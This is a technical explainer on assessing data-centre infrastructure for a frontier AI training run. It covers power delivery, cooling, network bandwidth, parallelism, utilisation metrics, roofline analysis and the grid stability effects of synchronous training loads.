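# Assessing compute infrastructure before a frontier AI training run

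## What a training cluster consists of and when it is assessed

A training cluster is a large group of processors that a developer uses together to train a single AI model. These processors, called chips for short, are accelerators built for the arithmetic of AI. They are either graphics processing units (GPUs), such as NVIDIA's, or specialised designs, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They sit in a data centre, which supplies power, cooling, network connections and storage. A frontier run, which trains a model at the limit of current capability, can occupy tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for months, so someone has to check beforehand that the infrastructure can support it.

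Assessors ask whether the site can carry the planned run, whether it is secure enough for the model that the developer will train there, and whether it is what and where its owner says it is. Engineers determine capacity with load tests and measurements. Assessing security also requires a judgement about which attackers to expect. RAND, an American research institute, has a scale for this from SL1 (amateurs) to SL5 (the priority operations of the most capable states). Outsiders who cannot enter the building often have to check the site's identity and location.

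These sites are very large. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI infrastructure, ranked the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for computing equipment. Colossus 2 followed with about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, with about 824 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. These are outside estimates, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The figures also measure capacity, so actual consumption may be lower, and a site may divide its chips among many jobs.

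The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. If that pace continues, assessors will repeatedly have to assess a site larger than any that has run before.

### From the grid connection to the chip

Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage, through one or more substations. *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (Challa, Zhou and Jhala, 2026) describes a design for distributing it from there that does not depend on any one manufacturer. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear (the switches and protective devices) distributes the power to identical blocks. Each block serves, for example, 2.5 MW of computing equipment and has its own transformer, standby generator, transfer switch, batteries and distribution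 units. At that size, a site with 100 MW of computing equipment needs 40 blocks in seven halls, with 40 generators and 480 distribution units. A site with 500 MW needs 200 generators and 2,400 distribution units in 34 halls.

Backup supply works in two stages. According to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) consists of a converter from alternating to direct current, a battery, and a converter back to alternating current. The battery powers the equipment during a short disturbance. If the disturbance lasts, the generator starts and the transfer switch moves the load to it. An assessor cannot assume that the generators could power the whole site, because backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak demand, and increasingly so at the largest AI sites, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

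Several more conversions follow before the power is usable. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (2026) analyses an example in which a transformer brings 35,000 volts down to 415 or 480 volts, the rack receives 240 volts, and further converters produce 400 volts of direct current, then about 48, and finally about 1 volt at the chip. Newer designs bring 800 volts of direct current to the rack. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, so the conductors can be thinner. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) cites NVIDIA's figure of a 45% saving in copper compared with 415 volts of alternating current.

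Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. Each rack of AI chips consumes 30 to 250 kilowatts, and racks above 100 kilowatts require liquid cooling, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and then to a coolant distribution unit, which passes the heat to the building's water circuit. That circuit carries the heat to fans or cooling towers outside. Davis (2026) points out in *Coolant distribution units can complicate commissioning* that this physically connects the building to the computing equipment in new ways. Dirt or a leak in the building's plumbing can now damage a server, so the two are hard to assess separately.

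A rack is a cabinet of servers. In the current generation that NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture* describes, each rack holds 18 servers with four GPUs each, 72 GPUs in all, and nine switch units that connect them. Up to 16 racks form a group of 1,152 GPUs, and the design allows 64 groups, or 73,728 GPUs.

Such a site has four networks. One connects the GPUs within each rack, and another connects the racks to each other. Together these two form the fabric, the high-speed network on which training depends. A third network leads to the rest of the data centre and to storage, which holds the training data and saved copies of the model. Administrators use the fourth, the management network, to configure and monitor all the equipment. It carries little traffic compared with the fabric, but an intruder who gained control of it could reach the whole site, so it matters as much to the security assessment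 as to the engineers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, therefore treats management as a separate zone, alongside computing, storage and external access.

### How many chips train one model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them in repeated steps. At each step the chips run a batch of data through the model, measure the error, and calculate the gradient, which is how each parameter should change to reduce that error. A frontier model is too large for the memory of one chip, and training it on one chip would take far too long, so developers divide the work in several ways at once. In data parallelism, separate groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different data. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic of a single layer among several chips. Pipeline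 parallelism gives different layers to different chips, which pass intermediate results along.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta combines these methods. Each copy of the model, or replica, occupies thousands of GPUs. Each replica processes its own share of the data, and then GPUs in the same position in different replicas exchange and sum their gradients, an operation called an all-reduce. If four replicas compute gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 2 for the same parameter, all four end up with 8. Each GPU then updates its part of the model and the next step begins. A normal step takes about 20 seconds. The system periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which the run can restart.

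A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs spans several buildings, and a message between buildings takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack. Meta therefore keeps each replica within one building, so that only traffic between replicas travels between buildings.

Every chip needs the sum before it can go on, so each step takes as long as the slowest chip. If all but one finish a step in 20 seconds and the last takes 25, the whole cluster loses a fifth of its speed. Engineers call a server that delays the others a slow node or straggler. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) uses a simulator to recalculate how long a job would have taken if the suspect servers had run at their ideal speed. The time saved shows how much of the delay they caused.

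A part that fails outright does more damage, because in fully synchronous training, the usual method, all chips must go back to the last checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs suffers a failure every 18 minutes and needs up to 10 minutes to restart, which can leave only 44% of the time for training. Meta raised this to 80% by letting the healthy replicas continue while the damaged one recovers. On about 32,000 GPUs, fully synchronous training still achieved 95% to 97%, so a good result on a third of the planned hardware is weak evidence about the whole cluster.

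### Units and ratios

Assessors describe all this with a few quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | One arithmetic operation on decimal numbers; FLOP/s is the number of them per second | Multiplying 1.5 by 2.5 is one FLOP |
| Peak throughput | The FLOP/s that the maker states for a chip at a given number format | NVIDIA's H100: 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers |
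| Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) | The share of peak throughput that goes into the arithmetic the model needs while training is running | An H100 that performs 0.79 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of such arithmetic has an MFU of 40% |
| Goodput | The share of elapsed time that produces training progress which is kept | Nine days of kept progress in ten days: 90% |
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | The total power of a site divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment | A site that draws 120 MW to run 100 MW of computing equipment: 1.2 |

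Peak throughput is the least informative of these on its own. The H100's data sheet gives 3.958 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, twice the figure in the table, because Nvidia assumes a shortcut for data in which many of the numbers are zero. Epoch AI halves the figure because, to its knowledge, most frontier training runs do not use the shortcut. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, a study of Google's TPUs by Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, criticizes peak figures more generally, along with any measure that equates a busy chip with a productive one. For example, a chip repeating work lost in a failure is busy but does not advance the training run.

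Goodput accounts for that loss. Google Cloud's *Monitor goodput with the ML Goodput Measurement library* lists the sources of lost time as start-up, waiting for data, saving and loading checkpoints, recovery from failures, and progress lost when a failure comes before the next checkpoint. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% effective training time, a closely related measure, for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, which means the job lost fewer than three days. Multiplying MFU by goodput gives the share of its peak that a cluster delivers over the whole run, so a cluster with an MFU of 40% and a goodput of 90% delivers 36%.

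Companies usually publish PUE as an annual average, but cooling takes more power on hot days, and the grid connection has to cover the peak. Google's average was 1.09 in 2025, whereas Epoch AI assumes a peak of 1.2 for companies like Google and 1.4 for most others. A figure in megawatts therefore means little unless one knows whether it refers to the computing equipment or the whole site. At Epoch AI's assumed peak of 1.2, the 1,037 MW of computing equipment at New Carlisle would correspond to about 1,240 MW for the whole site.

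### The order of assessment

Assessment begins with a design review, in which engineers compare the needs of the planned run with the drawings while changes are still cheap. The next step is commissioning, which tests the building's power and cooling in stages before any equipment depends on them. Davis, an analyst at the Uptime Institute, describes five levels of commissioning, from factory tests of single machines to a combined on-site test of the electrical and cooling systems. FMJ's *Beyond Traditional* counts seven because it includes the early design review and the final handover.

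Once the building can carry a load, technicians test the servers and then the network that joins them. They test the servers first because a faulty server can look like a faulty network. A trial run then puts everything under the kind of load that training will produce. The security assessment comes late because it has to examine the hardware and software actually installed. By then the design has fixed the walls, entrances and location, so a reviewer who ignored security at the drawing stage may find the faults too expensive to correct. The last stage is acceptance, when the developer decides to put the site into use.

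In practice the stages overlap. Large sites open in sections over months or years, so one hall may be training a model while builders are still working on the next. Song and colleagues estimate that a data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build and the corresponding grid work takes 5 to 10 years, with connection tests at the end that can cause further delay. A developer may therefore have to commit to an amount of power well before anyone knows which chips will use it.

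Operators in a hurry may skip stages altogether. Davis thinks operators of AI training sites are the most likely to skip full factory tests of their cooling units, or to test a few and assume the rest are identical. Testing a few units can reveal a design fault, since every unit would have it, but it won't catch a manufacturing defect in an untested unit. In a synchronous run, the failure of one unit can stop the work.

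### Who asks, and what they want to know

The developer wants to know whether the run will finish on time and how much it will get of the capacity it pays for. Developers often rent computing capacity instead of owning the site. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent from companies such as Oracle and Amazon. The site's owner needs proof that it has met the contract, and a lender needs to know that the equipment exists, works and can earn enough to repay the loan. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks. At that rate, New Carlisle's present capacity would have cost about $39 billion.

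Grid operators care mainly about how a site's load behaves, because a large site that suddenly disconnects or reconnects can disturb voltage and frequency for everyone else on the grid. Many operators therefore require ride-through, meaning that the site stays connected during a brief disturbance, and some limit how fast its demand may change. Song and colleagues report limits of 10 MW per minute in the Canadian province of Alberta and 60 MW per minute in Denmark. At Alberta's limit, a 1,000 MW load would need 100 minutes to reach full power. This would make it hard to comply during a training run that stops and restarts several times an hour, unless batteries or software smoothed the changes in demand.

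Governments have an interest in protecting these sites and overseeing how they are used. Help Net Security reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. A government that regulates AI or restricts chip exports also needs to know where the chips are and who uses them, which owners and tenants often keep secret.

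Outside auditors, who may work for any of these parties, judge whether the evidence supports the claims. Their independence matters most when the parties to the contract want the same thing. Davis observes that when an operator skips factory tests, it does so with its customer's approval. Both are in a hurry, so neither has much reason to insist on the tests.

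## Turning a planned training run into requirements

The pass marks for a training cluster follow from the run that the developer has planned. The calculation starts from two numbers, the size of the model and the amount of text it will learn from. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show how much arithmetic each token needs. On the way forward through the model, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Calculating the gradient on the way back takes two more operations of the same size, or 4 FLOP. This gives the standard formula:

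compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

The formula ignores some smaller items, mainly part of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others in the text and needs more compute as texts get longer. The formula also assumes a dense model, in which every token uses every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the parameters, and only those count in the formula.

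### The reference cluster

The example run trains a dense model of 2 trillion parameters on 42 trillion tokens of text. That is 21 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take from earlier research as the best use of a fixed amount of compute. The run needs 6 × 2 × 10¹² × 42 × 10¹², or about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It will take place at a hypothetical site, called the reference cluster, which has 100,000 chips with a peak throughput of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

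| Requirement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duration at 40% MFU and 90% goodput | 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 0.90) | about 64 days |
| Duration at 35% MFU and 90% goodput | The same, with 0.35 | about 73 days |
| Power for computing equipment | 100,000 × 2 kW | 200 MW |
| Power for the whole site | 200 MW × PUE of 1.2 | 240 MW |
| Size of a checkpoint | 2 × 10¹² parameters × 14 bytes | 28 TB |

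Lowering MFU by five percentage points adds nine days to the run. An assessor gets a pass mark by working backwards from the deadline. If the developer must finish within 70 days, MFU multiplied by goodput must be at least 33%. With a goodput of 90%, the trial run must reach an MFU of about 37%.

The 2 kW per chip includes its share of the server and the network. The 14 bytes per parameter reflect a common way of training: 2 bytes for the working copy of the parameter, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that the software uses to calculate the next change. Each save writes all 28 TB to storage, which must accept about 470 gigabytes per second to finish in one minute. Reading the training text takes far less bandwidth, only about 33 megabytes per second for the whole cluster at 4 bytes per token. Images need much more than text. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a model of infrastructure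 limits, gives an example in which eight chips training on images need about 2 gigabytes per second.

These chip values are illustrative but close to those of real products. NVIDIA lists 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic for a rack of 72 GB300 chips, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. That figure assumes the same shortcut for zeros as the H100's, so the usable peak is half that, 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads and writes its own memory, is 8 terabytes per second. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* puts the power of the chip alone at 1.4 kW, which leaves 0.6 kW for everything around it.

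Among newer chips, NVIDIA's Rubin reaches 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic without the shortcut, and AMD gives 5 × 10¹⁵ for its MI455X. About 62,500 Rubin chips or 50,000 MI455X chips would match the reference cluster's peak. NVIDIA's figure for a 100 MW Rubin site is 40,000 chips, or 2.5 kW per chip. This is close to the reference cluster's 2.4 kW per chip if the 100 MW includes cooling, and 25% above its 2 kW if it doesn't.

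Datasheets also change. In June 2026 NVIDIA listed Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, a preliminary value. By October its product page listed 19.2. An assessor therefore needs to record which version of a datasheet the calculation used. The assessor also needs to record the number format, because Rubin's peak throughput is more than four times as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and an MFU is ambiguous without it.

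### Where the time goes in one step

The 40% MFU in the example is an assumption. Engineers check whether a particular design can reach it by dividing one training step into arithmetic, memory traffic, communication between chips, and waiting. They calculate how long each part would take if only its own limit slowed it down, and determine which parts can run at the same time. The bottleneck is the longest part that cannot run entirely during another.

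*All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, gives the basic rule for estimating how long a step takes when it has two parts, such as arithmetic and communication. The step takes as long as the longer part if the two overlap perfectly, and as long as the sum of both if they don't overlap at all. These estimates differ by at most a factor of two, so even a rough calculation is informative.

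Suppose the model trained on the reference cluster has 100 layers, each with two matrices of 50,000 by 200,000 parameters, and each step processes 50 million tokens. The cluster's chips form 200 replicas of 500 chips each. Within a replica, pipeline parallelism divides the layers into 50 stages of two layers each, and tensor parallelism splits each stage among ten chips. Each replica receives 250,000 tokens per step and sends them through the pipeline in 250 microbatches of 1,000 tokens.

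| Part of the step | Amount per chip | Limit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 80% of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 3.0 s |
| Memory traffic | 6.4 TB | 8 TB/s | 0.8 s |
| Exchange among the ten chips of a group | 0.18 TB | 0.9 TB/s within the rack | 0.2 s |
| All-reduce of gradients between replicas | 0.016 TB | 0.1 TB/s between racks | 0.16 s |
| Waiting for other pipeline stages | 49 idle slots for every 250 working ones | None | 0.6 s |

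The arithmetic line uses 80% because, according to How To Scale Your Model, NVIDIA's H100 and B200 usually achieve only 80% to 85% of their stated peak. Memory traffic is large because a chip has to read its parameters again for every microbatch. The ten chips within a group exchange data because each calculates only a partial result, and they have to add these up in every layer, on the forward and backward passes. The waiting occurs at the start of each step, before the first microbatch reaches the last stages, and at the end, after the final microbatch has left the early ones.

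A chip can usually load data while it calculates, so the memory traffic adds no time. Much of the all-reduce can also overlap with calculation, because the gradients of the last layers are ready while the chips are still working on the earlier ones. The exchange within a group is harder to overlap, since the next layer needs its result. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a schedule that removes the waiting by postponing part of the gradient calculation to times when chips would otherwise be idle, but it needs roughly twice the memory.

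If only the memory traffic is hidden, the step takes about 4 seconds. The planned MFU of 40% allows 6 seconds, because the arithmetic would take 2.4 seconds at full peak. That leaves 2 seconds for whatever the calculation omits, such as slow nodes, the attention mechanism and imperfect use of the network. Arithmetic is the bottleneck, which a buyer should want because the chips are the most expensive part of the site. If the calculated step had been 7 seconds, the buyer would have known before ordering any chips that the design could not meet the plan.

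### The roofline test

Engineers can check a single operation more quickly by asking how much arithmetic it does for each byte it moves. They compare this number, the arithmetic intensity, with the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. For the reference chip the division gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 8 × 10¹², or about 312 FLOP per byte. How To Scale Your Model calculates about 298 for the H100 and 240 for one of Google's TPUs. An operation with a lower intensity leaves the chip waiting for its memory. OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* plots the result as a line that rises with intensity and then runs flat at the peak, hence the name:

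attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (intensity × memory bandwidth) and peak FLOP/s

In the matrix multiplications that make up most of training, the intensity roughly equals the number of tokens the chip processes together. Each 16-bit parameter takes up 2 bytes, and each token uses it for 2 FLOP, so 100 tokens give about 100 FLOP per byte. At that intensity, the reference chip could reach at most 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 32% of its peak. With microbatches of 1,000 tokens, the intensity is about 930 after accounting for input and output data, well above the point where memory bandwidth stops limiting the chip.

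With faster number formats, a chip must process more tokens at a time for its speed to be limited by arithmetic rather than memory. A Rubin chip needs about 210 tokens at a time with 16-bit numbers and about 460 with 8-bit numbers, because its peak arithmetic speed rises more than fourfold while the amount of data only halves. A developer who switches to 8-bit training without processing more tokens at a time may gain much less than the speedup listed in the datasheet.

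The same test works for the network, with network bandwidth in place of memory bandwidth. In the reference cluster, the exchange within a group of ten moves one byte for about every 33,000 FLOP. Inside a rack, the chip needs only about 2,800 FLOP per byte to stay busy, so the links are more than adequate. Between racks, where the GB300 has 800 gigabits per second per chip, it needs 25,000 FLOP per byte. The all-reduce runs between racks but moves only one byte for about every 375,000 FLOP, so it passes easily. A group of ten split across two racks would pass only narrowly, and it would fail at 400 gigabits per second, where the chip needs 50,000 FLOP per byte.

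### Peak FLOP/s that the network cannot feed

Buyers often make the mistake of comparing offers by total peak FLOP/s and saving money on the network. Suppose the reference cluster had a network of 400 gigabits per second and no fast links between the chips in a rack. The exchange within each group would then take 3.6 seconds instead of 0.2, longer than the 3.0 seconds of arithmetic. Chips with a 60% higher peak would cut the arithmetic to 1.9 seconds but leave the exchange at 3.6. The cluster would become about a fifth faster if the exchange and the arithmetic did not overlap, and no faster if they overlapped perfectly.

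A port can also deliver less than the speed on its datasheet. MLSYSIM models oversubscription, where the upper switches of a network cannot carry everything that the ports below them can send. If they can carry only half, a port rated at 800 gigabits per second delivers 400 when all the chips send at once, as they do in training. The all-reduce in the reference cluster could tolerate that, but a design that spread its groups of ten over two racks would fail the roofline test, even though every component met its specification.

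Experiments on small systems confirm how much the network can affect training speed. *TRANSIT* (2026) reports that the same 16 GPUs trained a model 2.4 times as fast with 400-gigabit-per-second network cards as with 100-gigabit ones. On the slower network, eight GPUs that kept some of their data in the servers' ordinary memory did 44% more arithmetic per chip than the 16, so half as many chips did about 72% as much work in total. Results from 16 GPUs may not hold for 100,000, though, and the effect depends on how the software divides the model.

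Some effects appear only in larger systems, so a small test cannot reveal them. *X-MoE* (2025) timed an exchange in which every chip sends data to every other, using 8 to 1,024 GPUs of the Frontier supercomputer. The time stayed fairly stable between 32 and 256 GPUs, then rose sharply. A Frontier rack holds up to 256 GPUs, so the researchers suspect that other jobs caused congestion between racks. They therefore kept these exchanges within groups of 256 GPUs. Mixture-of-experts models depend on this kind of traffic. ServeTheHome (2026) reports from Google's presentation of its latest TPUs that such models put much more load on the network than earlier ones did, so adding FLOP/s is not enough.

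The fastest available network is not always worth buying. In simulations in *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025), a slow network increasingly held back large models as the system grew, but extra bandwidth helped less once there was enough. The step calculation shows roughly where this happens. In the reference cluster, doubling the speed between racks would save at most 0.08 seconds per step.

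### How far a run can grow

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a three-month training run can become before chips spend too much time waiting for data. For H100 chips in servers of eight, they put this limit at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond it, model FLOP utilization (MFU) falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a three-month run becomes impossible because the training steps must happen in sequence and even the shortest message between chips takes some time.

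The limit exists because a larger run needs more chips, but the work they can share grows more slowly. Processing more tokens per step stops helping once the gradient is precise enough. In the paper's baseline, a run with 64 times as much compute can use only twice as many tokens per step. Each chip then gets a smaller piece of the work and communicates more for every FLOP. The result depends heavily on how the number of usable tokens per step is assumed to grow with compute. With a more favourable rule from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the limit rises to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which the paper treats as rather optimistic.

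The reference run is 40 times smaller than the 2 × 10²⁸ limit, but this margin gives an assessor little assurance, because the estimate of that limit assumes that chips never fail and that the work is divided in the best possible way. A badly designed network can waste most of the capacity of a much smaller cluster.

Hardware and methods have changed since 2024. Fast links now join 72 chips in a rack instead of eight in a server, which keeps far more traffic off the slower network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that the limit would rise about twentyfold if such links joined all the chips, so 72-chip racks probably raise it somewhat. Links between racks have improved less. Bandwidth per chip doubled from the H100 to the GB300, but 16-bit peak throughput rose two and a half times, so to reach that peak a chip now has to do about 25,000 FLOP for each byte it receives, up from 20,000.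 Google has built a larger network for its TPU 8t. NAND Research reports Google's claim that this network joins up to 134,000 chips, which can all send at full speed at once.

Software can also remove some communication from the training step. In *Agora* (2026), a system for training over the internet, replicas exchange gradients in the background while they compute. The paper argues that this exchange need not delay the arithmetic at any model size, though it does not claim a general law from two configurations. The method does not help with the exchange inside each replica, which was larger than the exchange between replicas in the reference cluster. *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) still cites 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP as the limit, but that figure is based on the hardware and methods of 2024.

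### Reinforcement learning needs a different balance

Everything so far concerns pre-training, in which the model learns from existing text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Writing the answers is called generation or rollout. It needs only the forward calculation, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, while training on the same token takes 6. Generation would therefore account for a quarter of the total FLOP.

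In practice it can take far more. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, generation can use 70% of the computing resources, and that one round typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a model of 32 billion parameters. Generation takes this much because a model writes one token at a time, and for each new token the chip has to read the parameters again, along with stored data about the text so far. If a chip works on 64 answers at once, it does at most about 64 FLOP per byte, which by the roofline test limits the reference chip to a fifth of its peak.

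Memory bandwidth matters more than peak FLOP/s when a job spends most of its time on generation that is limited by memory. If such generation takes 70% of the time, doubling the peak makes the whole job at most 18% faster, while doubling the memory bandwidth makes it about 54% faster. Google's latest TPU comes in two versions that differ in this way. The 8i, meant for generating text and for reasoning, has 20% less peak throughput but 32% more memory bandwidth than the 8t, meant for large-scale pre-training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*.

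Their networks differ too. Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure, told ITPro (*Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, 2026) that the company's usual way of connecting chips favoured bandwidth over low latency. The new layout for the 8i cuts latency by up to 50%. A network that passes every test for pre-training may still be poor for generation.

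Many developers now use separate pools of chips for generation and training, and an assessor has to check the balance between them. *RolloutPipe* (2026) points out that if the stages take turns, the training chips sit idle throughout generation. A few very long answers can prolong the wait. *ReFlow* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to run both pools at once and train on answers from a slightly older version of the model. This keeps the chips busy, but the training data is a little out of date.

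Separate pools also add a requirement that pre-training doesn't have. The generating chips need regular updates of the model, as *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and the schedule has to coordinate these updates with the delivery of finished answers. The reference model has 2 trillion parameters of 2 bytes each, so every update is 4 TB and would take 80 seconds over a single connection of 400 gigabits per second. An assessor should therefore ask how often the developer plans to send updates and by what route.

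## Testing power supply and cooling

The reference cluster needs 240 MW, including 200 MW for its computing equipment. An assessor has to find out how much power the owner has contracted, how much the site can receive on the start date, what happens when a part fails, and how the load changes from second to second. Each question needs different evidence, and a site with a sound contract may still have a load that the grid cannot tolerate.

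### Contracted and available power

A contract may promise firm power, which the utility must supply except in an emergency, or non-firm power, which it may cut when supply is short. In November 2026 PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, asked federal regulators to approve both kinds of service, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares proposals from six regional operators and finds that they differ especially on cost, curtailment, and whether a site must bring its own power supply. A contract for 240 MW may therefore guarantee less in one region than in another. An assessor should ask how many hours a year the operator may cut the supply and how much notice it gives. With a few minutes' notice, the developer can save a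 checkpoint and continue with fewer replicas.

Even firm power can be delivered late. Suppose only one of the reference site's transformers is ready on the start date, and it can carry 150 MW. At a PUE of 1.2, that leaves 125 MW for computing, enough for 62,500 chips, and the 64-day run would take more than 100 days. The assessor needs written confirmation from the utility that its equipment is in service, and then a test in which the site draws the full amount of power.

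Designers add spare equipment because some will fail. A hall that needs five UPS units and has six can still power its full load if one fails. A training cluster needs less protection than a bank's data centre because a run can restart from a checkpoint. The reference cluster takes about a minute to save a checkpoint, so batteries that last two minutes can give it time to save the latest progress, provided they also power the storage and the network.

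### Why the load swings

Most data centres run many small jobs, whose rises and falls in power use largely cancel out. In synchronous training, the chips all calculate together and then all wait together. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, explains that a chip draws close to its maximum power while it calculates, but can fall nearly to idle while it exchanges gradients or the system saves a checkpoint.

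If the reference cluster's computing load falls to 40% while the chips wait, it drops from 200 MW to 80 MW, a swing of 120 MW. If each training step takes six seconds, this could happen ten times a minute. The true swing might be larger. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) shows a rack whose power falls by 80% almost instantly. The same fall across the reference cluster would be a swing of 160 MW. *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* (Behr, 2026) reports drops of 300 MW at large sites.

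Generators cannot follow such changes. Jensen and colleagues put the ramp rate of a fast gas turbine at 10 to 20 MW per minute, so one turbine would need 6 to 12 minutes to change its output by 120 MW. In that time the load rises and falls dozens of times. The mismatch between supply and demand changes the grid's voltage and frequency. A large grid can absorb one such swing, but swings repeated at regular intervals can cause resonance, in which each swing adds to the last.

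Choukse and colleagues list the frequencies at which swings in power draw can be dangerous. Below 1 hertz (one cycle per second), long transmission lines can make whole regions of the grid oscillate against each other. Between about 1 and 2.5 hertz, neighbouring generators can do the same. From about 7 hertz upwards, the shafts of large turbines can twist back and forth until the metal fatigues or breaks. In the training job they measured, the swings were strongest between 0.2 and 3 hertz. A six-second training step corresponds to 0.17 hertz, just inside the paper's range of resonant frequencies, which starts at 0.16 hertz. Changing the batch size changes the step length and therefore the frequency, so a site that passes with one training plan may fail with another.

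The evidence of damage is weaker. According to Choukse and colleagues, a faulty power station in Florida, with a disturbance of about 200 MW, set off oscillations in January 2019 that caused no serious disruption. Jensen and colleagues appear to describe the same incident, but attribute it to an oscillating load and report damage to generators hundreds of miles away. Neither version involves a data centre. Julia Matevosyan, chief engineer of the Energy Systems Integration Group, told Behr that there is "no good understanding of what the limit is" for turbine shafts near a data centre.

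### Smoothing the load

Operators can reduce the swings at the chip, in the rack or at the grid connection. The table combines comparisons from Choukse et al. and Jensen et al.

| Remedy | How it works | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip power smoothing | The chip limits how fast its power changes and keeps it above a set floor | Wasted energy; some variation remains |
| Filler work | Software gives waiting chips useless calculations | Wasted energy; slightly slower training |
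| Capacitors | They store and release energy inside the rack's power supply | Up to about 60 milliseconds on NVIDIA's GB300 |
| Rack batteries | They charge while chips wait and discharge while chips calculate | Extra hardware and space |
| Site batteries | They smooth the total load at the grid connection | Swings continue inside the site |
| Staggered starts | Groups of chips start one after another | Lost time at every start; no help within a step |

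Chip power smoothing is the easiest option to adopt because recent chips already include it. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, keeping each chip at or above 90% of its rated power increased energy consumption by 10.5%. In the reference cluster, if the chips wait for one second in every six, the computing equipment consumes 1,080 megajoules per step, and a floor of 180 MW adds 100 megajoules, or about 9%. Over 64 days, the extra electricity comes to roughly 26,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $1.3 million at an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour.

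The smoothing is also incomplete. On NVIDIA's GB200, the power floor can be set no higher than 90% of rated power, while short peaks can reach at least 110%, so chip power can still vary by 20% of rated power. A utility that allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW would have to refuse one that relied on chip smoothing alone. Combining smoothing with other remedies may be enough. Dion Harris, a senior director at NVIDIA, told E&E News that enough remedies exist "to make sure there isn't a stability issue".

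Filler work can raise the minimum power draw further. Microsoft's version, Firefly, slowed training by less than 5%, but it needed many CPU cores to monitor the chips every millisecond. It also ties the filler to the training, so a fault in the filler can stop the run. When a developer rents the chips, the cloud company needs the developer's help to install such software.

Batteries waste much less energy. To keep the reference cluster's grid draw steady at 180 MW, they would have to absorb 100 MW for one second in each step, or about 28 kilowatt-hours. Smoothing a full stop would require about 70 times as much storage, or 2 megawatt-hours, if the grid's supply fell from 200 MW to 80 MW at Denmark's limit of 60 MW per minute. Alberta's limit of 10 MW per minute would require 12 megawatt-hours. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend rack batteries for the swings within a step and chip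 smoothing for starts and stops.

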